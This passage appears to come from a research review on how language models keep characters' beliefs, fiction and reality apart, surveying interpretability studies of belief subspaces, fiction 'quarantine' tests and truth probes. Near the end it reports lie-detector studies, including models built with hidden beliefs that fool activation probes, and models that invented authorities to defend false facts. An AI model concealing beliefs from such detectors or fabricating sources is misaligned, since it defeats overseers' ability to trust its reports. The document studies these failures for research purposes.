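A useful next step would be to apply a frozen probe for the character's view to such alterations. For example, another colleague might tell Noor about the swap, or the pitcher might be glass and the new milk clearly labeled. In either case, the text would still say that Noor did not see the swap, but she would know about the almond milk. If the probe still scored "oat milk" as true for Noor, it would be tracking the sentence about seeing rather than her belief. The visibility lookback needs the same test, because characters in CausalToM learn about each other's actions only by observing them.

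Models that reason before answering handle altered stories better, but they can still answer as if the story were the standard version. In one story from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), Jake puts toys in a box and labels it as shoes. A reasoning model correctly concluded that Jake would believe the box contains toys, because he had put them there himself. In another altered story, a model called the problem "a classic false belief task" and wrongly concluded that a character named Adu would not know where a flower was. The paper argues that noticing the difference requires visualising the scene, so the mistake need not come from a spurious pattern in the training data. However, the model's reasoning treated the story as the standard version, which is the kind of shortcut Ullman's objection predicts.

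## Stored values and the selector between belief, fiction and reality

Lookbacks explain how a model can retrieve a character's belief, but not how it keeps that belief out of its answer about the facts when the text gives both. In two papers from July 2026, Steele and colleagues study how models choose between the two, using items such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." A capable model answers "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about reality.

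Steele and colleagues argue that models store both colours in a common format and select between them where the question is asked, rather than storing each colour with a label for its frame, such as "blue, according to Anna", and looking for the label that fits the question. One of their papers examines belief in detail, and the other tests whether the same mechanism also handles paintings, hypotheticals and the past.

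### How the search for a subspace works

Both papers use distributed alignment search, which starts from a simple algorithm that the model might follow. For the cup, the algorithm could be "store the colour Anna thinks the cup is, then report it". Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue in the base text and green in the donor text. If the model follows the algorithm, exchanging the stored colour should change its answer from "blue" to "green". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the exchanged subspace over many pairs of texts to reduce the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the algorithm's predicted answer after the exchange. The researchers then count how often the exchange produces that answer on new pairs.

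The search covers all directions in the space because a single neuron often holds a mixture of variables. The original paper gives the example of a tiny network that computes "p and q" with two neurons, each responding to both p and q. Exchanging one neuron's value produces wrong answers, even though the network makes no mistakes in normal use. Rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees puts p in one coordinate and q in the other, and exchanging either one then has exactly the predicted effect.

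A subspace can pass this test and still represent something simpler than the variable it is named after. In a BERT model, the original researchers found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search then split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each representing the identity of one of the words.

To find out whether two frames share a mechanism, Steele and colleagues train a subspace on one frame and apply it unchanged to the other. Their score is

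transfer = (r_other − r_random) / (r_own − r_random)

Here r_own is the effect of the exchange in the frame used for training, r_other is its effect in the other frame, and r_random is the effect of exchanging a random subspace of the same size. If the three effects are 1.00, 0.83 and 0.33, the transfer is 0.50/0.67, or about 0.75.

### The same slot for believed and real colours

In the belief paper, Steele and colleagues first intervened at the word for the colour. They trained one subspace to control the answer about Anna's belief and another to control the answer about reality, then tested each subspace on the other question. The prompt included a few worked examples.

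| Model | Accuracy on belief | Accuracy on reality | Transfer between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

A random subspace reached only 0.03. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, transfer remained high at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. Transfer was also high (0.94) in the 14-billion-parameter model when the items described materials instead of colours. So the subspace that controls the model's answer about what Anna believes also controls its answer about what is real, almost equally well. Steele and colleagues conclude that the subspace is a general value slot, with no frame tag that affects the answer.

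The colour word's full vector does contain the frame. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe distinguished colour words in belief clauses from those in reality clauses with 100% accuracy in layers 1 to 28. This is unsurprising, because attention can carry information from "believes" to "blue" even in the earliest layers. But the frame information lies outside the part of the vector that controls the answer, so the probe result alone could easily mislead a researcher into concluding that the model chooses between labelled values.

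The evidence is weaker that the subspace is a "slot", meaning a place into which the model writes a value. The text states both colours, and the researchers intervene at the words that state them. The model's ordinary representation of the word "blue" would work equally well in both clauses without a frame tag, so the subspace may turn out to be something simpler than a slot, as the entailment subspace in BERT did.

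Steele and colleagues ran a somewhat harder test on inferred beliefs, using the items in which Carol sees only one of two people paint a cup. In Qwen2.5-14B, subspaces trained on stated and inferred beliefs transferred to each other, with scores of 0.74 and 0.79. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score was 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs and 0.89 in the other direction.

Inferred and stated beliefs depend on different parts of the text. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, while adding a clause about what she could see left a stated belief unchanged in 95% to 100%. When a character with a stated belief about an object's colour watched someone repaint it, GPT-4o-mini reported the new colour 91% of the time. When the character did not see the repainting, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time.

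But even in the inferred cases, the text names every candidate colour. A stronger test would use a value the text never names. For example, Ben could mix blue and yellow paint and cover the cup with it while Carol watches. If the subspace trained on stated colours could control the answer "green", that would be much better evidence for a slot.

### Routers at the question

The choice between the two colours seems to happen at the last token of the question. To show this, Steele and colleagues used a donor text about a different object and a different colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green." They copied a small subspace from this text into a neutral question about Anna's cup, one that mentions neither Anna nor reality. Without any intervention, models usually answered such questions with the real colour, in 75% to 100% of cases. There are three possible results:

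| Answer after copying | What the copied subspace does |
|---|---|
| red (the cup's real colour) | nothing |
| green (the bowl's colour) | carries a value |
| blue (the colour Anna believes in) | selects the belief frame |

The models answered "blue" in every case. Copying from a text about reality always switched their answers from the belief to the real colour, and they never answered with the donor's own colour. The selector hypothesis predicts the same kind of outcome for the Eiffel Tower and Big Ben.

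Different subspaces switch an answer to belief and to reality. Using the wrong one achieved at most 16% of the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, and 1% or less in Mistral and OLMo-2. The highest figure in other Qwen runs was 28%, just under the 30% limit that Steele and colleagues had set before testing the other model families. The two subspaces were also nearly perpendicular. The researchers therefore describe two routers, although the difference may partly arise because they trained one on questions that default to reality and the other on questions that default to belief.

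They also tested whether the models use these routers in ordinary processing. Without copying anything from another text, they removed the router's part of the vector at the question:

h_new = h − RRᵀh

In OLMo-2, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on Anna's belief from 0.956 to 0.000, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on the real colour from 1.000 to 0.022. The answers moved towards the other frame's colour. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.00 on belief and from 0.77 to 0.02 on reality. Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because such a subspace contains on average only about 0.2% of a 4,096-dimensional vector's squared length. Removing the wrong router also did little, which is stronger evidence because that subspace also came from a search.

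Copying the belief router into a question that already asks about belief should not change the answer, but this control failed in the Qwen models, where copying sometimes disrupted the answer. In Mistral the control was uninformative, because the answer stayed the same in 66.7% of cases with the router and 63.3% with a random subspace. Steele and colleagues attribute the Qwen failure to donor texts that produce slightly unnatural activations for such questions. Whatever the cause, the copied subspace seems to carry something besides the choice of frame. Results for the smaller Qwen model also varied with the sample of items. It met the researchers' accuracy requirements on only one of five samples, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model met them on all five.

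Models appear to use the same slot for beliefs about beliefs as for simple beliefs, but a different router. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on simple beliefs had 90% of its usual effect on questions about what Carol thinks Anna believes, and a subspace trained on these nested questions had its full effect on simple ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, the router for nested questions did not transfer to simple ones at all. Each of these results comes from only one model.

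### From belief to paintings, dreams and the past

The companion paper runs most of its experiments on three smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B. It covers nine kinds of frame other than reality: a painting, a film, a dream, a belief, reported speech, a hypothetical, a possibility, the past, and yesterday.

A typical text says that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. Probes on Qwen2.5-3B at this last mention recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, where chance is 25%. Both versions of the fact are therefore available at once, as the selector hypothesis requires.

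But this information is not tied closely to the cup. When the text also gave a real and a painted colour for a second object, probes at the cup recovered that object's colours with accuracy only 7 to 9 percentage points lower than for the cup's own. This gap disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves the value from the original sentence when needed, much as in a lookback. If so, a probe deep into a long novel might not recover the tower's location in the story, even though the model could still answer the question.

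The researchers then looked for a subspace that controls which of the two colours the model gives. These are the shares of answers that switched to the painted colour in Qwen2.5-3B:

| Exchanged subspace | Answers switched |
|---|---|
| one random direction | 0.583 |
| difference of means | 0.583 |
| one learned direction | 0.883 |
| two learned directions | 0.967 |
| four or more learned directions | 1.000 |

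The difference of means, which worked well for steering along truth directions, did no better here than a random direction. The random direction switched more than half the answers despite having no particular connection to the frame, which is a reason for caution about the method. Steele and colleagues explain this as the painted colour carrying over from the donor. To control for it, they used a donor with a different colour, as in the belief paper. The answer then switched to the cup's own painted colour, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases.

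Their main result is that an eight-dimensional subspace trained on one kind of frame also works on others. For example, they trained a subspace on hypotheticals, such as "if things were different, the flower would be white", and applied it unchanged to beliefs and past times. In all three models, every answer switched when the test used the same kind of frame as the training. The table shows the results for the other kinds.

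| Model | Transfer (average) | Transfer (range over three runs) | Share of answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.79–0.84 |

Random eight-dimensional subspaces switched 28% to 38% of answers. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count a transfer of 0.7 as a shared mechanism. All three averages reach this threshold, but the lowest runs for Qwen and Falcon3 do not. In a further test with one run per model, subspaces trained on the past switched 81% to 90% of answers about the future.

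It is less clear what the frames share. In these items, the choice is between the real value and one alternative, so a subspace that encoded only "give the alternative, not the real value" would transfer from hypotheticals to beliefs and paintings without distinguishing between them. Steele and colleagues say they have not tested whether the routers for two unreal frames are separate from each other.

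Their experiments with nested frames suggest that models can make finer distinctions. In "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", Alice's past belief competes with her present one. Routers for the two beliefs did not transfer to each other at all in Qwen and OLMo-2 models, while the value slot transferred at 0.90. The same pattern appeared for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting that someone believes to exist. A model would need these distinctions to follow a story in which Anna is wrong about where the tower is, since the tower then has one location in Anna's belief, another in the story and a third in the world.

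Possibility was the exception. When a text said that someone might believe the cup was blue, models often gave the colour the person actually believed it was, so their answers were too unreliable for the researchers to study the mechanism behind them.

These results partly answer whether a model uses one mechanism for all such contexts, as Fauconnier proposed for people. Probes for related frames, such as the past and yesterday, transferred to each other better than probes for unrelated ones. But belief was no more separate from hypotheticals than other kinds of frame were, although formal semantics treats belief reports as a special case. The items did not test the inferences that make belief special, such as those in the Iron Lady example.

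Fiction is the least well supported part of the comparison. The transfer tests represent it with paintings described in a single sentence, and subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models. A painting can show a cup in a different colour, but a story also has events, characters and consequences. The researchers did show that a painting router works with other wordings, such as "the painting depicts", but not with continuous prose.

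### The value reported and the value used in a rule

A model may report one value but reason from another. To test this, Steele and colleagues gave models a text with one frame and a sorting rule, under which blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones go to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the recipient it names.

| Model | Subspace trained to change | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
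|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | the colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | the recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | the colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | the recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

After an exchange that turned a blue cup red, Qwen reported that the cup was red but still assigned it to Anna. In Falcon3, the same kind of exchange changed the recipient about half the time, so the separation is much weaker in that model. Pythia could not apply the rule even without an intervention.

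The training method may exaggerate the separation. Any change that makes the model output a different colour word lowers the loss for the colour subspace, even if it doesn't change the information that the rule depends on. The result therefore shows that the colour influences the two answers through different directions, but not that the model normally holds two colours for the cup. The test also used only one rule and one run per result.

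Models' ordinary answers give some independent support for treating reporting and inferring as different abilities. Large commercial models made no mistakes in recalling the real and painted colours of eight objects. On questions that required deriving the painted colours from a rule, the strongest models scored between 0.90 and 1.00, but Llama-8B scored only 0.31.

If the separation holds more generally, correcting a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is might not stop it from planning a trip to the wrong city.

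### Whether the search creates what it finds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised a general objection to this kind of evidence. Distributed alignment search uses a map from the network's vectors to the variables of an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different vectors at each layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has some vector that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the inputs and writing in whatever vector gives the required answer.

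They showed that the problem occurs in practice by testing language models with random weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". These models could not do the task, but complicated maps still produced the predicted answers 100% of the time. Maps restricted to linear subspaces matched the models' real abilities more closely, though they sometimes scored higher than the model. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the learned map failed.

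Steele and colleagues restrict the search to linear subspaces and test the results on new items and other kinds of frame. A lookup table would probably fail these tests. The restriction to linear subspaces is also reasonable, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that holds such a variable in a non-linear form. But a random subspace in a trained model is a limited baseline, because it is chosen without any search. Running the full search on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much control the search can produce without a learned mechanism. The original paper on the method did this for small networks, and the search had more success as the network became much wider than its input.

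A newer criticism also applies to linear searches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a search can combine two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. The researchers found such combinations in language models, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

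Suppose that a model's vector has two coordinates, (f, s). The coordinate f records whether the text contains a belief report but has no effect on the answer. The coordinate s determines the answer, with the believed colour for positive values and the real colour for negative ones. The base vector is (−2, −1), so the model gives the real colour, and the donor vector is (2, −1). Exchanging f alone does nothing, and so does exchanging s, which is −1 in both. But the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 combines them. Exchanging the vectors' positions along it gives

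(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

and the model now gives the believed colour. The exchange has turned a difference in f into a change in s, a step that the model itself never takes.

The controls in the belief paper rule out some versions of this. Since the donor's colour never appears and the right colour differs from item to item, the output direction can't simply favour one colour word. It must select between the colours in the text, so the models probably have some kind of selector. It remains uncertain whether the frame named in the question normally sets this selector, or whether the search has connected the frame and the selector.

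The removal test does not settle this, although Steele and colleagues present it as evidence that the routers lie on a pathway the model uses. In the example, removing the diagonal direction from the base vector gives

(−2, −1) − (−1.5, −1.5) = (−0.5, 0.5)

and s becomes positive, so the answer changes here too. Removal can therefore have an effect whenever the subspace includes a direction that influences the output.

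*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a similar illusion and a better check. The researcher discards the part of the subspace that has no effect on the output and repeats the exchange with the rest. If the effect remains, the illusion is less likely. In the example, only s would remain, and the exchange would have no effect.

The size of a learned effect can also be misleading. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare copying a learned subspace with copying the whole vector at the same place, which involves no training. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole vector changes the log odds of an answer by 4 and copying a learned part changes them by 6, the remaining part must change them by −2. They found that subspaces trained with the usual loss had larger effects than the whole vector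 in most places they tested, including some where copying the whole vector had no significant effect. Training towards a fixed target effect removed most of the excess, so it came largely from the training objective and not from the network.

This comparison would be straightforward for the value slot, since copying the whole vector at the colour word should also change the colour. Changes in log odds would be more informative than the share of answers that switch, because the share can't show an excess once the answer has switched. The comparison is less suitable for the router, because copying a whole vector from the donor text could also copy the donor's colour.

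No other research group seems to have published a replication or a direct criticism of either paper. The results agree across several model families, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but the experiments use the same methods and mostly the same short sentences about colours. The mechanistic experiments also used models much smaller than current commercial ones, although larger models answer the same kinds of questions correctly.

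### Remembered facts

In the cup items, the text also supplies the "reality" value. The cup is imaginary, so the model has no stored colour for it, and "in reality it is red" gives it a labelled value just as "in the painting it is green" does. An answer of "red" shows that the model can follow the label "in reality", but not that it can disregard the text and answer from stored knowledge, as it must to give the Eiffel Tower's real location after reading that the tower is in Rome.

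If a story about the tower never mentions Paris, no word in the prompt holds the real location, so a researcher has no obvious place to swap it for another. The model has to recall "Paris" from its weights, perhaps only after the question makes clear that the answer should be the real location. The router would then have to trigger this recall instead of choosing between two values in the prompt.

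Copying the reality router from a cup item into a question about the tower would test this. If the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", that would mean the same selector also covers remembered facts. If the answer stayed "Rome", the router would be selecting only among statements in the text, and the model would need another mechanism to return to its own knowledge. The obvious candidate is the direction that Minder and colleagues found, which switches a model between following a passage and relying on memory. Both groups worked with versions of Mistral 7B, so researchers could test the router and the direction in the same model and check whether either can replace the other.

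## When a record of the frame keeps pretended content out of sincere answers

A network can record the frame perfectly and still not use that record when it answers. For example, Steele and colleagues could read the frame from the vector at the colour word, but only from outside the part that controlled the answer.

A small invented model shows how this can happen. Let r be 1 if the prompt has placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, t be 1 if the prompt presents this as fiction, and q be 1 if the user asks about the real world. Each is otherwise 0. Suppose the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris" is

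score = 5r − 3 − w·r·t·q

The −3 is the learned preference for Paris, and 5r is the effect of having read that the tower is in Rome. If the network stores t in a separate coordinate, a probe can read t with an AUROC of 1 whatever the value of w, but w determines whether t affects the answer.

| Text in the prompt | Question about | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | reality | −3 (Paris) | −3 (Paris) |
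| news report | reality | 2 (Rome) | 2 (Rome) |
| novel | the novel | 2 (Rome) | 2 (Rome) |
| novel | reality | 2 (Rome) | −3 (Paris) |

With w = 0, the model says the real tower is in Rome after reading the novel, even though the record that the novel was fiction is intact. Changing t from 1 to 0 does not change the answer. With w = 5, the model answers "Paris", and changing t from 1 to 0 switches the answer to "Rome".

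### Six tests for quarantine

To find out whether a real model resembles the second version, researchers could give it the same passage twice, once as part of a novel and once as a news report. The passage should contain a claim that the model would accept from a report, such as that the Eiffel Tower now closes on Tuesdays, as well as the less believable move to Rome. They could then run six tests, each more demanding than the last:

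1. **A probe can read the frame.** State at the start whether the text is a novel or a report, and train a probe at a later mention of the tower to tell the two apart. The model fails if the probe does no better than chance on new passages.
2. **The probe reads more than a surface cue.** Train the probe on texts that contain the word "novel". Test it on stories that signal fiction in other ways, and on book reviews that use the word but describe the real tower. The result is a failure if the probe follows the word.
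3. **Changing the record changes the answer.** Copy only the frame's subspace from the report into the novel, then ask which day a tourist should avoid. The record does no work if the model is no more likely to say "Tuesday" than after the same exchange between two novels.
4. **Sincere answers stay the same.** Ask where the tower really is, with and without the novel in the prompt. The model fails if "Rome" is more common with the novel. It must also answer "Rome" when asked about the novel, because otherwise it could pass by ignoring the text.
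5. **Inferences stay the same too.** Ask for a walking tour of Rome, or for an estimate of how many people see both the tower and the Colosseum in one day. The model fails if it relies on the novel's location without saying so, even if it answers "Paris" when asked directly.
6. **The separation lasts.** Repeat the questions after thousands of words of other text, after a change of topic, and after the user insists that the tower is in Rome. The model fails if the novel has more influence under any of these conditions.

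A model could also pass the tests of sincere answers and inferences without keeping a record at the tower's name. It might instead work out the frame each time someone asks a question, as it would with something like a lookback.

The inference test could use questions like Sutradhar and Roger's. One of their false facts is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They ask for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital, its approximate height above sea level, and the name of the highest national capital in North America. They also ask which ferries have the best views of New York's skyline, a question that assumes the city is on the coast. If the same claim came from a novel, a model with good quarantine would plan the trip around Ottawa and recommend the ferries.

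The challenge test needs a comparison without the novel because pressure alone can change a model's answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which sustained persuasion led models to assert that the Earth is flat. Only the novel's additional effect would count as a failure of quarantine.

### How existing results fare

The table shows how the tests apply to four cases: Steele and colleagues' selector between stated colours, Minder and colleagues' switch between a passage and memory, an untrained Qwen3-8B given a false fact in Sutradhar and Roger's tag, and Penman's method of editing gradients while training on documents.

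| Test | Colour selector | Passage or memory | False fact in the prompt | Edited gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the frame | yes, at the colour word | yes, along one direction | partly: words for falsity appear after false facts | untested |
| More than a surface cue | partly: routers transfer between kinds of frame | partly: the direction works without a written instruction | partly: true and false facts use the same tag | untested |
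| Changing it changes the answer | yes for the router, unless the search created the link | yes, on most items | untested | untested |
| Sincere answers stay the same | yes if the text states the real colour | mostly, when told to ignore the passage | unclear: the prompt presents the fact as true | mostly: 76–94% of answers reject the content |
| Inferences stay the same | mixed: the two models tested differ | less reliable when the answer takes another step | no, but the model usually names its source | untested |
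| Separation lasts | doubtful over distance, otherwise untested | untested | yes under challenge, otherwise untested | untested |

None of these experiments puts a story in the prompt and then tests whether the model can return to a remembered fact. There is also little evidence on whether the separation lasts, which matters because a user may ask a real question long after a story has ended.

### Opinions that change after debate and reading

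Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how a model's positions change as its context fills up. They asked a question, gave the model a task, and asked the question again with the task still in its context. There were four tasks:

- In a debate, two models each defended one side of a moral dilemma or argued about whether to comply with a potentially harmful request.
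- In persuasion, one model tried for ten rounds to change another's position on the same kinds of question.
- In reading, a model received up to 80,000 words from publications by or about conservative or progressive figures.
- In research, a model found and summarised material on such figures itself.

After reading or doing research, the models answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and abortion. They also did practical tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant may imply support for veganism. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for attempts that relied on supplying information.

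| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
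| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

After reading, Gemini changed its actions about twice as often as its stated positions, so asking it directly would have missed much of the change. Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions within the first few rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

These figures don't all measure failures of quarantine. A political essay presents its claims as true, so it may shift a model's answers by persuasion. The debates are closer to pretence, because each model defends an assigned side. But each model also reads its opponent's arguments, and its later answers could change because of those arguments or because of its own. Researchers could separate the two effects by having a model argue its assigned side with no opponent.

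Some of the change may also be ordinary variation between answers. On a second measure, the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and Geng and colleagues counted movement toward the opposite end of the scale as positive, so moves from 30 to 55 and from 80 to 55 both count as 25 points. GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points after debates. A model that picked a random number each time would average 25, because an answer on one side of the scale has more room to move toward the opposite end. GPT-5 probably doesn't answer at random, but the main results include no comparison with asking the question again after an unrelated conversation.

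The direction of the changes is better evidence. After in-depth reading, the models' stated positions moved towards the politics of the source. Their answers were mostly progressive at the start, so random variation would tend to make them more conservative. It can't easily explain why progressive texts made them more progressive, although this effect was smaller.

Geng and colleagues also tried to identify which parts of a text had the effect. For three conservative texts and ten survey questions, 90.0% of Grok 4's stated positions changed after it read the full text. The figure was the same when they masked the 200 sentences most related to each question and when the model read only those sentences. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information on the topic. The results fit the weaker conclusion that either part of the text was enough, and they cover only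 a few texts. Still, a record attached to individual claims, such as "this is only true in the novel", might not stop an influence that remains after the most relevant claims are removed.

The study didn't cover creative writing or measure how long the changes last.

### Suppositions followed by a question about reality

The experiment by Li, Yu and Ettinger on vegetarian cats is a more direct test, because it pairs a supposition with a sentence that begins "In reality". Their percentages allow a simple measure of leakage:

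leakage = (p_reality − p_none) / (p_supposed − p_none)

Here p_supposed is how often the model prefers the pretended answer within the supposition, p_reality is how often it does so after "In reality", and p_none is how often it does so with no premise. A value of 0 means the supposition has no effect on statements about reality, and a value of 1 means it affects them as much as it affects statements within the supposition.

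For GPT-3, the calculation is (28.0 − 14.7) / (71.3 − 14.7), or about 0.23, so about a quarter of the effect carried over into its statements about reality. The value is 0.71 for RoBERTa and MPNet and 0.92 for GPT-2, where nearly all of the effect carried over. BERT has no meaningful value because the supposition didn't increase its preference for the pretended answer. Part of the leakage in these older models may come from the word "vegetarians" rather than from the supposition.

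For newer models, the closest evidence comes from false facts that a prompt presents as true. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, the original Qwen3-8B relied on such a fact in 30% of its answers. It cited the prompt in about three quarters of those, so 8% of all its answers used the fact without citing the prompt. After training on 500 documents for each of 40 other false facts, the model relied on new false facts in 57% of its answers. It cited the prompt in less than half of those, so 32% of all its answers used a false fact without citing the prompt.

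Naming the source gives only weak protection against false content. The content still enters the model's reasoning, but the reader can see where it came from. Without the attribution, the model's answer looks like knowledge. In two sample responses, a model trained on many more facts invented authorities to support the false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger also report that models act on false facts more often when those facts are written in a narrative style. Nobody seems to have tested whether this also holds for text the prompt clearly labels as fiction.

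No published experiment seems to give a current frontier model a long story that contradicts known facts and then check both the model's direct answers and its inferences about the real world. The closest is a test by Lampinen and colleagues, in which two short stories changed truth readings in Gemma much less than conversations did.

### What would make a reading a belief

Behaviour can show that a sincere answer has changed, but not whether a truth probe reads what the model takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief:

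- **Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Someone learning an unknown language would likewise start with whether it is raining, and not with monetary policy.
- **Coherence.** The readings should be logically consistent, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading.
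- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output.

To illustrate use, they imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then chooses the newspaper, that is some evidence that the representation guides its answers.

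Each condition is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed why accuracy alone isn't enough. They trained small neural networks as probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Last-layer probes trained on other topics were 82.6% accurate on scientific facts, but only 40.8% accurate on negated versions of those facts. Adding the original scientific facts to the training data, along with negated sentences about companies, raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

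They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Later probes dealt with negation, but the wider problem remains, because researchers can only train and test probes on settled facts. For those facts, "true" may coincide with "true and easy to verify online" or "true and believed by most Westerners". Testing for coherence doesn't solve this, because the claims that are true in a novel can be coherent too.

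### Whether a reading that follows the frame can be a belief

After the chakras conversation, Gemma's truth probe ranked false answers about chakras above true ones but still ranked generic facts correctly. When a direction reverses with the subject matter, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different method of decoding. Gemma's direction therefore fails their uniformity condition if it is taken to represent truth in the world.

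The direction might track what the current character accepts. A character who believes in chakras can also accept that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. If the direction tracks the character's views on both subjects, it hasn't reversed, and the researcher has compared it with the wrong labels.

Researchers would have to establish that the active frame is reality before they could read a belief about the world from such a direction. This two-step method could still be uniform, because Herrmann and Levinstein allow for complicated decoders, such as ones that read more complex sentences at later layers, if the same procedure works across topics.

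However, the first step needs its own evidence. If researchers can decide after seeing the results that a topic belonged to another frame, they can reverse any score below 0.5. Suppose a probe has AUROCs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 on three topics, an average of 0.43. Reversing the first two gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, an average of 0.83, although nothing in the model has changed. Researchers therefore need to choose their method of identifying the frame before they see the results, and test it on new conversations.

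The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained offers an alternative, because it usually recovered world truth under a persona prompt without first identifying the frame. It may not work as well when the pretence comes from training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

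Cooney also built 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this was partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

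The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini mostly kept saying it was Qwen, even when they tried to break the role. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When they gave it less plausible personas from an honesty test, then told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

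Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. By that standard, Gemini may have believed it was Qwen in the first case and only played a part in the others. A test of quarantine should therefore make the pretence explicit. If a prompt simply asserts something plausible and the model accepts it, the model isn't pretending, so no pretended content has leaked.

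### Whether a model has a sincere frame at all

A more basic objection is that a model has no sincere answers to keep free of pretended content. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters, one of which is the helpful assistant. In their view, the assistant says that the capital of France is Paris because that is the best way to stay in character. They write that there is no "true authentic voice" underneath and that "it is role-play all the way down". They focus on the base model, before developers train it further to act as an assistant.

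Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, tries to guess it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The model never chose an object at the start. They think that it doesn't commit to one character either, but maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

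On this view, asking the model where the tower really is makes it switch from the role of narrator to the role of assistant, rather than leave the novel and return to its own beliefs.

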